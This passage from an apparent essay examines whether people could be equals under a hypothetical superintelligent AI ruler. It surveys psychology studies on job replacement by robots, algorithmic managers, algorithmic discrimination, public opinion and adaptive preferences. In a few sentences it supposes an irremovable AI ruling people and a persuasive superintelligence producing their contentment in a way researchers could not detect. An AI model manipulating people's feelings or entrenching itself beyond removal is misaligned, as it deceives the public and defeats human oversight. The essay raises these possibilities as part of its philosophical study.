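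Designers could try to prevent such cuts by making the commitment impossible to change. Greedy governors could not then alter it, but citizens who found a mistake in it could not correct it either. If citizens can amend it, they have kept some power, and an organised group might capture that power. Mohseni recommends making binding agreements while people can still halt the development of AI that does not need people, because an agreement made later would reflect the AI's stronger position.

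Somebody would also have to write the commitment, deciding whether people who arrived later got a full share (migrants to Qatar do not) and whether a sick person with the same income as her neighbours had an equal share. If five engineers wrote it, everyone else would have to trust that they had not included a secret exception for themselves. If all the citizens wrote it together, they would be using a collective power that nobody in the reference case has. The result would also bind their grandchildren, who would have had no say in it.

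## How people respond to machines placed above them

When the people of the remote province learned that their governor had always been a machine, they might have felt relieved or humiliated. Nobody has lived under such a governor, but some people already work under programs that assess them and set their pay. Psychologists have also compared how people react when a machine does something to them, such as taking their job or criticising their work, and when a person does it.

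These experiments can show whether people feel lowered by a machine superior as they do by a human one, but not whether they are in fact unequal. Kolodny's theory implies that anyone who felt inferior to the machine was mistaken, and Pettit's eyeball test implies that someone who felt at ease could be mistaken too.

### Losing a job to a robot

In *Psychological reactions to human versus robotic job replacement*, Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni (2019) asked people to imagine a firm replacing its staff with either new employees or robots. Reynolds (2019) reports in *People prefer their jobs to be taken by robots, not other workers* that 67% of those who imagined this as observers preferred human replacements, compared with 40% of those who imagined losing their own jobs.

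People tend to be less upset at losing their job to a robot than to another person, apparently because they compare themselves less with machines. A cashier who loses her job to another cashier may wonder what the other woman has that she lacks, but she is unlikely to wonder this about a self-service till. *Employees less upset at being replaced by robots than by other people* (2019), a university summary of the research, describes 11 scenario studies and surveys of more than 2,000 people in Europe and North America. People who had recently become unemployed showed the same pattern. The threat to self-worth was also smaller when participants imagined losing their job to a person who relied on AI, perhaps because they gave that person less credit.

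This fits the idea that people rank themselves against other people. But the experiments are more about rivals than superiors, since a robot that takes a cashier's job does not give her orders. The participants also thought that robots threatened their economic future more than human replacements did. People may therefore resent a machine less even when they think it is worse for them. Fuchs thinks employee representatives could conceivably resist automation less strongly than outsourcing. If so, workers might be slow to organise while strikes could still disrupt services such as trains.

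### Taking orders from software

Experiments on management come closer to the reference case, and their results are less comforting. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes five preregistered studies by Jago and colleagues. In some of them, a manager based on GPT-3, an early language model, gave live instructions and feedback. Participants felt they had lower status under an algorithm than under a human manager and reported more negative emotions.

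However, they seem to have felt lower than other workers, not just lower than the machine. According to the review, people take an algorithmic manager as a sign that their work is simple. If a hospital gives its surgeons a human manager and its porters an app, the porters learn something about how management regards them. In the reference case the AI rules everybody, so being ruled by it would not mark anyone as less important than their neighbours. The finding is therefore good evidence against putting only some people under machines, but weaker evidence against putting everyone under one.

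People may also dislike the idea of a machine manager more than the experience. The review also describes a field experiment in which workers hired online showed no significant differences in performance, motivation, sense of fairness or willingness to continue, whether AI or a human managed them. Yet people surveyed for the same study strongly disapproved of replacing human managers with AI.

Criticism from a machine may hurt differently from criticism by a person. Liao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Shame or Anger?*, compared reactions to scenarios in which either a leader or an AI tells an employee that he has failed to meet expectations. Criticism from the leader evoked more shame, while criticism from the AI evoked more anger. They also surveyed employees of nine Chinese firms. Shame was associated with trying to improve at work, and anger with avoiding difficult tasks. The scenarios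 were about a third person, so participants may have been reporting how they expected other people to feel. Still, the difference is relevant to equality, because someone who is ashamed has accepted, at least partly, that he looks small in another's eyes, while someone who is angry usually thinks he deserved better.

### Less outrage, but more complaints about being a number

People also seem to be less outraged when a machine treats them or others badly than when a person does. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues (2022) told participants about a technology company that hired almost no women because the first screener rated female applicants lower. Half the participants read that the screener was an algorithm, and half that it was a human recruiter. On a scale from 0 to 100, average outrage among 770 Americans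 was 61 for the algorithm and 73 for the recruiter. The difference is 0.42 standard deviations, somewhat less than what psychologists conventionally call a medium effect.

The result was not statistically significant in the first 240 people recruited, so the researchers enlarged the sample. Doing so is normally suspect, but they registered the enlargement publicly and found the effect again in five other studies. The largest, with 1,503 people chosen to resemble the British population, found a smaller difference of 0.26 standard deviations. An average of 61 still indicates a lot of outrage.

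Bigman and colleagues attribute the difference to perceived motive. Participants thought the algorithm was less prejudiced than the recruiter, and this accounted statistically for their milder reaction. But Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson (2022) report the opposite in a conference poster, *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans*. Across four studies, 1,252 participants thought an algorithm was more motivated by sexism than a human who did the same thing. Bigman worked on both projects, so it is hard to dismiss either result as the work of a rival camp. People may not have a settled view about whether a machine can be prejudiced.

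People more consistently think that an algorithm overlooks things. Newman, Fast and Harmon (2020), in *When eliminating bias isn't fair*, asked 199 working adults about a company that was promoting or laying off half its workforce. Participants who read that an algorithm had chosen the workers rated the decision's fairness 4.21 out of 7. Those who read that managers had chosen them rated it 4.92, a difference of 0.50 standard deviations. Participants believed that the algorithm considered more factors than the managers did but gave less weight to qualities such as leadership and attitude.

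In another of their experiments, 197 students read about performance reviews and rated their agreement with statements such as "this evaluation process would just reduce me to a number". Agreement was 0.75 standard deviations higher for reviews by algorithms than for reviews by managers. Lavanchy, Reichert and colleagues also found, in four studies, that people in the role of job applicants considered recruitment by algorithm less fair.

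The effect was much smaller among people with something to lose. Newman and colleagues told 1,654 employees of a large university about a new way of deciding promotions, layoffs and pay. The employees rated an algorithm only 0.11 standard deviations less fair than a human team. They rated neither highly, giving the algorithm an average of 3.35 and the human team 3.52 on a seven-point scale.

People are less humiliated by a machine than by a person, yet they complain that it treats them as a number. Both reactions make sense if people think that a machine can feel neither contempt nor respect for them. A recruiter who turns a woman down may despise her, and an algorithm presumably does not. But a recruiter may also notice that she spoke kindly to the receptionist, which she expects an algorithm to miss. Bigman and colleagues likewise found that a company gained less credit for reducing gender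 inequality when its algorithm did this than when its employees did.

A superintelligence would probably change both reactions. It would know far more about the villagers than any human official could, so they would have less reason to complain that it ignored their personal qualities. But if it talked to them about their parents' graves and remembered what they said, they might start to care what it thought of them, and then it could humiliate them. The people in these experiments mostly regarded the machine as a tool, so their milder reactions are a poor guide to how people would respond to a ruler that seemed like a person.

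In a study with 189 participants, Newman and colleagues found that people thought it fairer for humans to set bonuses, with the option of consulting an algorithm, than for an algorithm to set them. Participants still thought the algorithm's decisions less fair when humans could adjust its figures by up to 10%. People seem to care who makes the decision, even when a human can change it slightly afterwards.

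### What people say they would accept

In *Ruled by Robots*, a laboratory experiment by Chugunova and Luhan, over 60% of participants preferred an algorithm to a human for redistributing income among them, though not because they feared the human would be biased. Yet they rated the decisions more favourably when a human had made them. According to the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition's (2022) account of the study, participants accepted a redistribution if it followed some principle of fairness, even one they did not share, but reacted strongly against decisions that followed none. An AI that kept everyone's wealth equal might therefore satisfy even people who would have preferred a different rule.

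Brookings' *When do consumers prefer algorithmic versus human decisionmakers* reports that consumers surveyed about everyday decisions chose an algorithm over a human 52.2% of the time. Their choices depended mainly on practical matters such as cost, speed and accuracy.

In 2021 IE University in Spain asked 2,769 people in eleven countries how they would feel about reducing the number of national parliamentarians and giving those seats to an AI with access to their data. Among Europeans, 51% were in favour. Support reached 66% in Spain, while 69% of British respondents were opposed. The answers probably reflect people's views of their parliamentarians as much as their views of AI. Under this proposal, the remaining parliamentarians could presumably outvote the AI.

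People are much more cautious about superintelligence itself. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, published a survey of 2,000 American adults in October 2025. In it, 64% said superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it was proven safe and controllable, while 5% favoured fast development without regulation. The institute's campaigning is a reason to treat the result with some caution, but slightly loaded wording would not easily explain so wide a gap. The 64% also includes both people who might welcome a safe superintelligence and people who would refuse any.

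These survey results are compatible. Someone can want an algorithm to divide a sum of money, or even to hold a few seats in parliament, and still not want to live under a machine that nobody can remove. None of the surveys covers the reference case, and answers about it might not mean much. Most people have never had to think about it, and the field experiment on management suggests that they are not very good at predicting how they would react.

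### Contentment and adaptation

Suppose the AI has ruled for sixty years, and almost everyone tells researchers that they are happy and feel equal to their neighbours. These answers would not be enough to show that people are equals, since they may be content because they have what they need or because they have stopped wanting what they cannot get.

Philosophers call the second possibility adaptive preference. Jon Elster, a Norwegian philosopher, named his 1983 book on the subject *Sour Grapes*, after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are not worth eating. The Indian economist Amartya Sen gave an example from a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the great Bengal famine began. Nearly half the widowers said their health was poor or indifferent, but only 2.5% of the widows did. Sen thought it very unlikely that the widows were healthier. In his view,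 they had learned to expect so little that they did not think their condition worth mentioning.

People may fail to complain even before they have had time to adapt. In *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) paid 382 people to make iron pickaxes in the computer game Minecraft. Each worker made three ten-minute attempts. After each one, a manager rated the worker as a beginner, intermediate or advanced, which earned nothing, 20 cents or 50 cents. Human managers, who were skilled players, paid an average of 29 cents. A program based on human-written rules paid an average of 18 cents, but workers did not rate it as less fair overall, and their motivation did not detectably fall.

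When human managers gave the ratings, workers thought a rating unfair if it was lower than their own opinion of their skill. This mattered much less to them when the program gave the ratings, but it mattered again when a human manager gave them after seeing the program's advice. Dong and colleagues suspect that people take less offence at a low rating when they do not think anyone meant it as an insult. They warn that this could allow "silent exploitation", because employers who pay too little usually have to worry about angry workers.

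Whether the program exploited anyone is debatable. By the workers' own ratings of their skill, they should have earned about 28 cents on average, but people are not always good judges of themselves, and the human managers may have been generous. Motivation and the sense of fairness did fall under a second program that paid only 11 cents. The experiment lasted about forty minutes, most of the workers were young men, and they could not talk to each other, so they could not find out that others were earning more. Even so, the result is a good reason not to treat a lack of complaints as proof of fair treatment.

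One way to distinguish contentment from adaptation would be to give people other options and see what they chose. The villagers could read about how their grandparents governed themselves, discuss it without the AI listening, run their own affairs for five years, and then vote on whether to bring the AI back. A vote to bring it back would be hard to dismiss as adaptation, but people who could hold that vote would no longer be living in the reference case. A very persuasive superintelligence might also have produced the contentment directly, and researchers who relied on it for their data might not be able to tell.

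People could adapt by changing what they value about being human. Xu and colleagues (2025) discuss the idea that people who see robots as highly capable of thinking and acting may come to regard these abilities as less important to humanity, so that they can still feel special. Under a superintelligence, people might decide that their warmth or sense of humour is what matters, and that making decisions was never very important. They might be right, but there would be reason to suspect that they believed it because it was comforting.

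A defender of the AI can fairly reply that supporters of democracy have adapted to their circumstances too. People who grew up with elections tend to like them, and a villager who misses her vote may only be missing what she was used to. Adapting is not always a mistake, either. A man who takes up swimming after losing a leg has not deceived himself about the value of swimming. If we discount people's contentment because their circumstances shaped it, we have to discount their discontent as well. An aristocrat who has lost his title, for example, may feel degraded even though he has only become other people's equal.

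People's feelings about the AI cannot settle whether it is their superior. What they think of each other, however, is part of their equality of social standing. If villagers under the AI stopped asking for each other's opinions, or came to despise neighbours whom the AI often corrected, they would lose some of that equality even if they were all happy. Researchers could observe this in how people spoke to each other, without asking whether they minded.
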